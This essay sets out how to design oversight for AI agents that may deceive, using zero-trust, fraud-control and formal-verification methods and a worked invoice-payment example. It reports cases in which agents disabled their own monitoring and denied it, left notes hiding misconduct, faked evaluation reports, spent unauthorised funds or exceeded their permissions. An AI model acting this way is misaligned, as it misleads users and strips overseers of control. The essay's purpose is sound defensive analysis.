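# Designing oversight institutions that assume AI systems will sometimes deceive

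## What it means to assume that an AI system will sometimes deceive

An oversight institution is the set of people, rules, records and technical checks that an organisation uses to decide whether to accept an AI system's work and the system's reports about that work. Its designers have to decide early what to assume about those reports. They can assume that the reports are honest but sometimes mistaken, or make the harsher assumption that some will be false in ways that favour a particular result and that nobody will know beforehand which ones.

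The choice has become pressing with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision and then report what they did. A company might have an agent process its 10,000 supplier invoices a month. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order and the delivery note, pays or refuses, and records the reason in one line. The accounts staff used to look at the delivery notes. Now they read only the agent's reasons, so they see nothing that would reveal a false one. Developers try to train deception out of their systems, and the harsher assumption concerns whatever deception remains.

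### Deception, error and invented facts

Deception is output that leads someone to a false belief, and does so because the false belief serves some outcome. This definition does not require the system to intend anything in the human sense. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses a similar definition borrowed from the study of animal signals. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief differs from what the sender itself believes.

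That last condition, which concerns what the system believes, is awkward for an overseer. Taken literally, it would count an agent as deceptive if the agent wrongly classed a genuine invoice as fake but passed it as genuine anyway, even though its statement was true. Overseers can check a report against the world far more easily than they can read a system's beliefs, so the practical test is whether the statement is false and whether the system made it because the falsehood brings some advantage.

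The invoice agent can go wrong in several ways that look alike in its report. It may misread £1,540 as £1,450, which is an error. It may cite a plausible number for a delivery note that does not exist, because language models produce plausible text; researchers call this hallucination. Or it may deceive, by reporting a match with a delivery note it never opened because the task only counts as finished once there is a match. According to Chen and colleagues, better data and more capable models reduce hallucination, whereas deception calls for adversarial testing and changes in how people govern the system.

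Real cases are not always easy to classify. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that had solved a question by running code and had no web page to cite, although its instructions required a citation. It uploaded a file so that it could cite it, which is hard to explain except as a way of meeting the requirement. In another case, a model failed to find some earnings figures for a California county and presented invented ones, which could be hallucination or deception. One way to tell is to change what counts as success. If the invoice agent stops reporting false matches once "no delivery note found" also counts as a finished task, it was reporting them to finish the task. Many false matches and few false refusals are a reason to run that test, though a faulty scanner could produce the same pattern.

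### Acting on a false report without proving intent

An accounts clerk can hold a payment simply because the delivery note is missing. The clerk is deciding whether to accept a report, and can reject a false one whatever the intent behind it. Intent matters when a court punishes a person. Financial auditors have long made this distinction. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, directs them to look for material misstatements "whether due to fraud or error" and leaves the legal finding of fraud to others.

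OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows a similar order in its instructions to outside developers, with the agent stopped before anyone investigates. When the company's monitor stops an agent, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry the work automatically, to preserve the records, and to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended task. The stop may come too late, since the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not undo what the agent has already done.

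Intent would be hard to prove, so an institution that needed a confession or a settled theory of machine intention before it could reject a report would reject very few. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about rule-breaking it had already caught. The models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of this may have been genuine misunderstanding, and its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

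### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two internal coding jobs in which agents had weakened the software that monitors them for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the workplace chat, and took this as a reason to silence the alerts. Another agent, whose case OpenAI discovered on October 6, removed a program's monitoring so that the code would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

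OpenAI thinks the agents may simply have pushed too hard to finish the job, which it calls "benign" over-persistence, but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. The false denial was deception if it served to get the work accepted, but it could also have been a mistake about an earlier edit. Either way, the user was left believing that the monitor was still there, and a company that waited for an explanation before restoring the monitor would still be operating without it.

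These cases followed a series of others. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October. Not all involved deception (one agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, which is trespass), but several did. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents left notes for their own later use "many" times to conceal mistakes or misconduct. One note read, "Be transparent only if asked". *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* (Shepparton News) summarises an earlier OpenAI report of models that had tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions.

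The widest collection of incidents comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report's companion catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (steps to avoid detection or conceal what happened). It found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent's concealment could have fooled even a user who looked closely. METR left out tests built to provoke misbehaviour, which answers the complaint that researchers had set the models up.

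METR also found the catalogue somewhat reassuring. None of the 44 agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. OpenAI's October cases are less reassuring because an agent did remove a monitor, although the company found out.

Present evidence suggests that AI systems deceive mostly for small gains. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* states that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious steps to gain long-term power. Similarly, AISI ran hacking exercises with fixed rules and found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, though none was prompted to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so a company cannot rely on upgrading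 to a more capable model to solve the problem.

This evidence is a limited guide to how often an invoice agent would deceive, because much of it comes from developers' own tests and training runs, and paying invoices is more routine than hacking exercises. These limits do less to weaken the claim that the agent will sometimes deceive, since routine work also has hard cases, such as an illegible scan or a lost delivery note. Chen and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive under the right conditions. Designers don't need that stronger claim to assume that a system will sometimes deceive, because deception has been found in the products of more than one leading developer and nobody can yet show that a given system is free of it.

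### Why the cases do not give a rate

A count of published incidents is the end of a long multiplication:

published cases = tasks done × share that involve deception × share examined × share caught when examined × share published

For the collections above, outsiders know the left-hand side and very little of the right. Three of the four OpenAI cases that Forlini describes in October happened in June, and the company learned of them only in August or September. Publication is voluntary. METR picked 18 incidents from its own tests as the most interesting in a quick review; it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. It took 24 more from public documents, which an AI agent searched, and received two anonymously from companies. Twenty-one of the 24 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested its models. This may show only that Anthropic publishes more detail.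 METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

AISI did measure cheating attempts as a share of test runs. But an automated monitor counted the attempts, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds. The tests were also hacking exercises, so the results are weak evidence of how often an AI system would cheat when handling invoices.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing terms matter. Suppose the accounts staff find six false reports in a month. If they found them by examining 500 invoices at random, with a check that flags 60% of false reports, then about ten of the 500 were false, which suggests some 200 in the whole month. If the check flags only 20%, the estimate rises to 600. Both estimates have a wide margin of error because six is a small number. If the six came to light because suppliers complained, no estimate is possible.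 Assuming that a system will "sometimes" deceive therefore means treating the rate as unknown and above zero until someone measures it on the job in question.

### Zero trust

Political theorists have their own arguments for building distrust into institutions, but the practical methods for AI oversight come mostly from computer security and fraud control.

Security engineers used to defend a network like a walled town, checking people at the gate and trusting them inside. An attacker who got through the gate then met little resistance. Zero trust does away with the trusted inside: no person, device or program earns trust from who or where it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the idea its standard form in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). In NETSCOUT's *Interpreting NIST SP 800-207*, the network security firm explains that a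 system on this model treats every request as if it came from an open, hostile network. NIST's seven tenets come to this:

1. Count every data store and computing service as something to protect, the list of suppliers as well as the link to the bank.
2. Secure all communication, including traffic that never leaves the building.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session. Permission to read invoices gives no permission to edit bank details.
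4. Decide each request by a policy that weighs who or what is asking, the state of the machine it runs on, and how it has been behaving.
5. Keep measuring the security of every device and program connected with the organisation.
6. Check identity and permission before allowing access, and go on checking as conditions change.
7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, networks and traffic, and use it to improve the defences.

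The organisation still extends trust, but for a stated reason and a limited time. Rolling Thunder Security, a site that explains the standard, describes this trust as "never implicit".

The tenets leave a large gap for AI oversight because they govern what an agent can access but not whether its reports are true. An invoice agent can prove its identity, run on an approved machine, open only the files it is allowed to open, and still report falsely on what it found in them. A designer has to extend the principle from requests to claims, and accept a claim only after a check that does not depend on the honesty of whoever made it. This approach is called verification-first.

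### Fraud control and the fraud triangle

People who control fraud have always had to guard against insiders with legitimate access. They assume that some people in any large group of trusted employees will cheat, and that references and interviews will not identify them in advance. So they apply controls to everyone, including the honest majority. For example, a second person counts each cashier's till, and honest cashiers do not take offence at this.

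The best-known explanation of why trusted people cheat comes from the criminologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). They had money troubles they felt unable to share, saw a way to solve them secretly through their position, and had found a justification, often that they were only borrowing, that let them still think of themselves as honest. Auditors now call these conditions (pressure, opportunity and rationalisation) the fraud triangle, and some of them apply to AI systems better than others.

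Opportunity carries over best to AI systems, because it depends on how people arrange the work. An agent that both checks a delivery note and writes the only record of the check has the same opportunity to deceive as a clerk who does both. Chen and colleagues count gaps in supervision among the conditions that trigger deception. Monitoring reduces the opportunity but does not eliminate it. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic and acting as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

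Where a person might be under pressure from gambling debts, an AI agent is under pressure from its training, in which a scoring program rewards some outputs over others. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom Forlini quotes, argues that when the scoring program fails to detect a cheat "it pays out anyway", and that such cheats then become more likely. The task can add to the pressure. If the invoice agent must match every payment to a delivery note, it has no honest way to finish when a note is lost. The company can easily reduce this pressure by accepting "could not verify" as a proper answer.

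Rationalisation is the part of the fraud triangle that applies least clearly to AI systems. Some agents do produce text that resembles it. One OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, wrote in its working notes that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent from it. But AISI found that models often cheated without any written reasoning about the cheating, and that some considered whether an act would be cheating and then went ahead. Notes that show no sign of cheating are therefore weak evidence of honest work. Employers use codes of conduct and good example to counter rationalisation in people, but these have no obvious counterpart for an AI system outside its training.

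The triangle also leaves out ability, which can be taken for granted in a bookkeeper but needs separate assessment in an AI system. METR includes it by sorting its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. An agent's ability to conceal its actions may improve overnight when the supplier replaces the underlying model, which doesn't happen with a clerk, so controls that were adequate can be useless a few months later.

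### A deceptive system and a deceptive company

Regulators, customers and outside auditors mostly learn about an AI system from the company that runs it, so they have to consider both that the system may mislead the company and that the company may mislead them.

What OpenAI calls the "wiki incident" involved both misconduct by its agents and silence from the company. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Silence is less serious than lying, but it left the public with no reason to suspect anything. Closer monitoring of the agents would not have fixed that, though a duty to report might have. Fortune (2026) notes that no US legislation required the disclosure, while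 the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two.

*Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), by the advocacy groups AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and EPIC, is about distrust of companies. The groups write of these companies that "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option". They call for vigorous enforcement of existing laws, bold rules that are easy to administer, and a requirement that companies bear the burden of proving at each stage that their systems are not harmful. The burden of proof is a useful idea for AI oversight generally. But a company that accepts it in good faith can still meet it with false evidence if its AI wrote the evidence.

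Forlini reports that on October 6 a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. If the reports had gone unnoticed, OpenAI's staff could have repeated them to a regulator, believing they were true. The user whose agent denied removing the monitor would likewise have told any inspector that the monitor was running. Overseers could also be misled by the AI systems they use. METR used an AI agent to search for incidents and a Claude model to grade their severity, and AISI used a language model to spot cheating, although AISI tested that monitor against examples that people had identified by hand.

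In the invoice company, the finance director might tell an auditor that 99% of last month's payments matched a delivery note. She took the figure from the agent's log and believes it. The auditor can question her, correctly conclude that she is honest, and still approve a false figure. The auditor needs to find out where the 99% came from and whether it agrees with records the agent did not write, such as a sample of the suppliers' signed delivery notes.

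## Limiting what a false report can win

Checking every claim an AI agent makes against independent records could take as much effort as doing the work by hand, so designers first list the decisions that rely on the agent's word. For each one, they work out what the agent could gain from a false report, then rearrange the work to reduce that gain. A company can do this before it has any way to detect lies, and the changes reduce the gain even from lies that go undetected.

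The list has to cover the company's loss as well as the agent's gain. An invoice agent has no use for money, and in most of the cases from 2025 and 2026, agents gained an accepted task by deceiving. But a company that pays $5,000 for goods that never arrived has lost $5,000 whatever the agent gained, and a dishonest supplier who notices which false invoices get paid will send more of them.

### Listing the decisions that rest on the agent's word

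Fraud-control managers already have a procedure for this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published *A Framework for Managing Fraud Risks in Federal Programs* in 2015. The framework has four components: commit to fighting fraud, assess the risks, design and carry out controls, then evaluate the results and adapt. An agency shows commitment by naming a unit to lead the work and giving it the authority to do so. In the invoice company, the manager who promised savings from the agent should not have that job.

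The list belongs to the assessment. GAO tells managers to estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, decide how much risk they will tolerate, examine whether existing controls are suitable, rank the risks that remain, and write it all down in a fraud risk profile. The profile for the invoice agent might start like this:

| What the agent reports | Decision that rests on it | What a false report would win | Who might notice anyway |
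|---|---|---|---|
| The goods arrived and match the order | Pay the invoice | A finished task for the agent, and the price of the goods for a supplier that sent nothing | Possibly nobody |
| There is no delivery note | Refuse the invoice | A hard case out of the way | The unpaid supplier |
| The supplier confirmed its new bank account | Change the payment details | Every later payment to that supplier | The real supplier, once a payment is late |
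| This new supplier is genuine | Add it to the approved list | A standing way to get paid | Possibly nobody |
| 99% of last month's payments matched | Check less, or raise the agent's limit | More room for all the other lies | Nobody who relies on the agent's log |

False refusals are the least worrying because an unpaid supplier will complain. The most valuable lies are about bank details and the monthly total, and a company that thinks only about individual invoices could easily overlook them.

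Managers tend to neglect the last component of GAO's framework. When GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies in 2023, a third did not regularly monitor or evaluate their antifraud work, and half did not regularly make changes in response to evaluation findings. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026), a technical appendix to the framework, gives managers methods for this component. For an AI agent, managers also need to redo the profile whenever the supplier replaces the model.

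### How a payment limit changes the exposure

Suppose 20 of the agent's 10,000 reports each month falsely claim a match, and the agent may pay up to $5,000 without a second approval. The false reports can then lead to at most 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 in payments a month. If the company raises the limit to $50,000, that maximum rises to $1 million, even though the agent makes no more false reports.

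The ceiling matters most if somebody steers the false reports towards the largest payments, as a dishonest supplier would. If the false reports fall on invoices at random, the loss depends on how large those invoices are. Suppose 9,000 invoices are for $5,000 or less and average $1,000, another 900 are for between $5,000 and $50,000 and average $15,000, and 100 are larger. About 18 of the 20 false reports would then fall on small invoices and about two on the middle group. The comparison below assumes that the second approver catches every false report on a payment above the limit.

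| | $5,000 limit | $50,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most that 20 false reports can win in a month | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss if they fall at random | $18,000 | $45,000 |
| Payments that need a second approval | 1,000 | 100 |
| Staff time at five minutes each | 83 hours | 8 hours |

The higher limit saves 75 hours of work but adds $27,000 in expected losses, or $360 for every hour saved, which is too much. With one false report a month instead of 20, each hour saved would cost only $18, and the higher limit might be sensible. The right limit therefore depends on the rate of false reports, which the company doesn't know at the start. Until it has measured that rate, the lower limit is the safer choice.

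### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read orders, delivery notes and invoices, and to submit payments. It doesn't need to edit those records, add suppliers, change bank details or alter the log of its own actions. A lie about a new bank account achieves nothing if only a member of staff can change the account, and must first phone the supplier on a number already on file.

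Restricting the data an AI system can see only partly limits what it can gain from a false report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which governs the data a program can reach, from action control, which applies at the moment the program acts and governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. An agent that takes over a clerk's login can do everything the clerk could, including things that everyone simply trusted the clerk not to do.

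*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical case very close to the invoice agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, wrote this guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that is made to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

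In ten of 122 runs of an AISI hacking exercise, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, with no attacker involved. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that these included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade one of its maintainers to approve a change. The agents did not have to break out of the test environment because it let them do more than AISI had authorised.

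Least privilege creates the friction that the imaginary company wanted to avoid. The agent gets stuck whenever an unusual invoice requires a permission it lacks, and someone has to deal with it. Staff add a permission to clear a backlog and forget to remove it, so the agent's access grows again. Least privilege also doesn't stop the agent from reporting a false match and paying the invoice, because its job requires the access to do both.

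### Short-lived credentials and agent identity

Credentials are digital keys that a program uses to prove it is allowed to do something. ASD and its partners recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is done and, as in zero trust, checking permission at every request. An agent that works round the clock pays about 14 invoices an hour. At that pace, a thief could make 10,000 payments with a key that lasts a month, but only three or four with one that lasts 15 minutes. Theft is a common enough worry that NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens, a widely used type of credential, from attackers.

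Someone has to run the service that issues the keys, and payments stop when it fails. Expiring keys also do little against a dishonest report, because an agent that lies about an invoice will use a fresh key to pay it. The company gets more protection if each key works for only one invoice, with the payee and maximum amount copied from the purchase order. A false report can then win no more than the value of a real order, and only for the supplier named on it.

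ASD and its partners want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys, shared with no other agent. They also want the organisation to keep a register of approved agents and their roles, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on it. Agents may not change their own privileges. When one agent delegates work to another, the delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

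NIST's own work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NCCoE is still inviting comments on the project's scope through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and replaces "AI". NIST staff have also begun a series of posts. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future* in August, and Booth (2026) followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

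The most restrictive advice from ASD and its partners is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The $5,000 limit may make each payment low-risk, but in the example the agent pays out about $9 million a month on its own authority. A company that followed the advice strictly would let the agent propose payments and have staff make them.

### Segregation of duties

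Segregation of duties splits a task so that no single party can both commit and conceal a wrong. In an accounts department, the person who orders goods does not sign for them, and the person who pays the bills does not reconcile the bank statement. ASD and its partners suggest clearly separated roles for AI agents too, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the invoice company, warehouse staff could record deliveries, one agent could do the matching, a simple program could make the payments, and someone in accounts could compare the bank statement with the orders.

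Segregating duties adds little protection if each party reads only what the previous one wrote. For example, a program that pays whatever the matching agent marks as "matched" has a separate role but checks nothing. Parties can also collude, and agents built on the same model can miss the same fault without colluding. Segregation slows the job down even when it works, and a chain of agents makes it harder to trace a mistake to its source.

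*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that divides roles and information among AI agents. Among its agents, the Composer drafts a text from source documents, and the Corroborator compares the draft with those sources and sends it back if it finds an unsupported claim. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources, and a draft usually needs 85 to pass. Each agent can fetch documents only through the functions the code gives it, and the Critic has no function that fetches sources, so the separation doesn't depend on the Critic obeying an instruction.

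Waites reports that the system completed 327 of 474 small writing tasks, at an average cost of 29 cents. The Corroborator judged 733 drafts and found at least one unsupported claim in 381 of them (52%), although the Composer's instructions forbade fabrication. In the 98 tasks with a full cycle of reviews, the Critic's scores rose by an average of 25 points from first draft to last.

One task was impossible because the Composer had to summarise the themes of a literature review but received a file containing only search results. It invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. The Composer then pointed out the problem and asked for clarification, but the Corroborator rejected that too. A plain list of the search results passed the Corroborator, but the Critic gave it 28. The Composer scored 85 only when it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. Reviewers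 can evidently reward an honest refusal, as the invoice company would by accepting "could not verify". But the Corroborator's second rejection looks like a false alarm, since by Waites's account that response only acknowledged the mismatch between the task and the file.

The study does not show that separating the agents reduced the number of false claims. Waites ran no comparison with a single agent doing all the work, or with agents that were only told not to look at certain files. The 52% is the Corroborator's own count, which no panel of human experts checked, and it includes true statements that the sources did not document. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as a sign of genuine quality control, but random decisions could produce the same split. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, and the system drafted the paper under Waites's direction. Waites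 acknowledges many of these limits and proposes the missing comparisons.

The design is still useful to copy because it shows that withholding information in code is practical and takes little effort. The important choice is who gets the sources. Accounts staff who read only the invoice agent's reasons are in the Critic's position. Anyone who checks payments needs the Corroborator's access, which here means seeing the delivery notes.

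### Second approvals and how they become routine

Under two-party approval, no one can complete an important action alone. ASD and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

At the $5,000 limit, the invoice company's approver sees 1,000 payments a month, or nearly 50 each working day. On average, two of the 1,000 are false. Someone who has been right to click "approve" several hundred times in a row will soon do it without looking, and the control will then no longer catch false payments. The guidance from ASD and its partners recommends human approval at many points but has no advice on how to keep people from approving out of habit.

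Part of the remedy is to change what the approver sees. If the screen shows the agent's reason above a button, the approver is judging only how well the agent writes. It is harder to approve a payment without reading if the screen shows the signed delivery note and the approver has to type in the quantity. Requiring fewer approvals would also help. Reviewing 100 payments instead of 1,000 would allow 50 minutes for each in the same 83 hours, but raising the limit to do this would leave 900 middle-sized invoices with no second look. It would be better to exempt payments for which the warehouse scanner has already recorded the right quantity.

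### Spending limits and split payments

An agent that is not allowed to pay $50,000 on its own can still make ten payments of $5,000. An agent under pressure to finish may find that smaller payments go through, even if it has no plan to steal. ASD and its partners warn about this kind of loophole.

A cap on total spending is a weak safeguard because it has to leave room for honest business. If the agent normally pays out $9 million a month, a cap of $10 million would stop it from emptying the account but would not stop 20 false reports worth $18,000. Caps on narrower totals work better. The company could require approval once unapproved payments against one purchase order, or to one bank account, pass $5,000 within 30 days. The second of the ten payments would then need approval, but so would many payments to an honest supplier who sends a small invoice every other day. If the company made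 an exception for that supplier, splitting would work again there.

Somebody with several bank accounts can still split a large sum among them or spread it over several months. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a job. If each new agent had its own $5,000 allowance, the limit would do little to restrict total payments, so the company should count payments by order and account, whichever agent makes them.

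Limits on speed reduce the damage from sudden failures. A maximum of 30 payments an hour, about twice the usual pace, would keep a fault that begins at 2 a.m. to 180 payments by the time staff arrive at 8. Those payments could still total $900,000 if each were for the largest amount allowed. A speed limit also causes a backlog at the end of a busy month.

### Delays and reversible actions

A delay before payment gives other evidence time to arrive. The warehouse may report that goods are missing, or a supplier may return a call about its bank details. Many suppliers allow 30 days to pay, so waiting often costs no more than an early-payment discount. But the delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the payment. People usually get around a delay by claiming that a payment is urgent, so the agent should not be able to shorten the wait by marking an invoice urgent.

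Some actions cannot be undone. In August, ASD (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not put the customer back. A month earlier, ASD (2026) had advised organisations to make sure they could review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do.

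Whether a payment is reversible depends largely on who receives it. If the company overpays a regular supplier by $5,000, it can deduct the money from the next invoice. If it sends the same amount to a fake supplier, it will probably never recover it. The limit could therefore be $5,000 for suppliers with a long record and $500 for new ones, though this would slow down honest new suppliers. A patient fraudster can get past this by trading honestly in small amounts until the higher limit applies. The company also can't recover a payment, even a reversible one, until somebody notices that it was wrong.

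### Expanding authority in stages

ASD and its partners advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and widen their access step by step, keeping the option to narrow it again. The invoice agent might spend its first months proposing payments for staff to make, then pay up to $500 by itself, and later up to $5,000. In the meantime, the company pays for both the agent and the clerks who repeat its work.

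The weak point is the evidence for each promotion. If staff rely on the agent's own figure of 99% matched, the agent can win a higher limit with a false report, and that limit is worth more than any single invoice. Staff need to check a random sample of invoices against the delivery notes instead, but a small sample can mislead them. If 20 of an agent's 10,000 reports are false, a check of 500 random invoices has more than a one in three chance of finding none of them, even if staff recognise every false report in the sample.

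A clean record on small payments is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones, which more often involve partial deliveries and disputed quantities. A good trial doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards either, since agents may act differently during evaluation, as ASD and its partners point out. The company therefore has to keep checking after each promotion. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the record covers only the old one, so the agent should go back at least one stage.

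## Requiring work that can be checked without trusting its author

Payment limits and restricted access reduce what can be gained from a false report, but the company still has to decide which reports to accept, ideally without redoing the work. Some work is much easier to check than to do. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error. Once someone offers 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, whether or not that person is honest.

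Designers can use this asymmetry to make it practical to verify an agent's work before accepting it. They require the work to come with evidence that a simple program can check.

### Checking a certificate step by step

A reader can check a proposed solution by testing it against the problem, but the answer "no solution exists" gives them nothing to test. Security analysts often need this second kind of answer, for example when they use a program called a solver to find out whether any attack on a system is possible. Solvers are large programs that sometimes get this wrong, so researchers have them produce a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a much smaller program can check.

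Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a miniature example. Two statements, x and y, can each be true or false, subject to four conditions:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The solver reports that no combination meets all four conditions. Its certificate adds line 5, "x must be true", which cites conditions 1 and 2, and line 6, "contradiction", which cites line 5 and conditions 3 and 4.

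To test line 5, the checker sets x to false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true, which breaks condition 2, so line 5 holds. For line 6, the checker starts with x true. Condition 3 then forces y to be true, which breaks condition 4, so the checker accepts the certificate. If line 5 had cited conditions 1 and 3 instead, the checker would have found no contradiction and rejected the certificate.

Anyone can try all four combinations of true and false for two statements, but 100 statements have about 10³⁰ combinations. The checker doesn't have to search through them, because the certificate lists the lines to use at each step. This keeps the checker small, although the certificates can be large (up to 4.6 gigabytes in Philipp's tests). A rejection doesn't prove the answer wrong, since a correct answer can come with a faulty certificate. Designers therefore lose some correct answers, but they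 never have to judge whether the solver is honest.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

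Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step against the rules of logic. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, and Lean's users certified it the next day. They applied four tests from a blog post published the week before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

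1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted an exported copy, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

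The first test was easy to pass because other people had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that included the statement.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof, but nobody has to trust the tool because Rubinstein published the scripts and other people got the same result from their own checks. Cryptographic proof of which model wrote the 17 million lines would have added nothing, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

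The kernel is also software, and in July a bug caused it to accept an invalid proof. The proof, published by Ramana Kumar, was an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that an outdated version of a second, independently written checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours of the bug report.

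The proof assistant Lean now comes with four extra proof checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its method never accepts a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) warns that bugs in the compiler could still undermine the checker. Running several checkers adds some independence, because they are deterministic programs with different code. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how con-leche was created and reports that the checker's creator has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to.

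### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Only some of the work OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 came with a certificate. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. By Xena's count, about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

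None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step in a complete formal proof. The withdrawals are weak evidence about the other manuscripts without code, most of which may be correct. But a reader who wants to know whether one is correct has to check the mathematics by hand or wait for someone else to do so.

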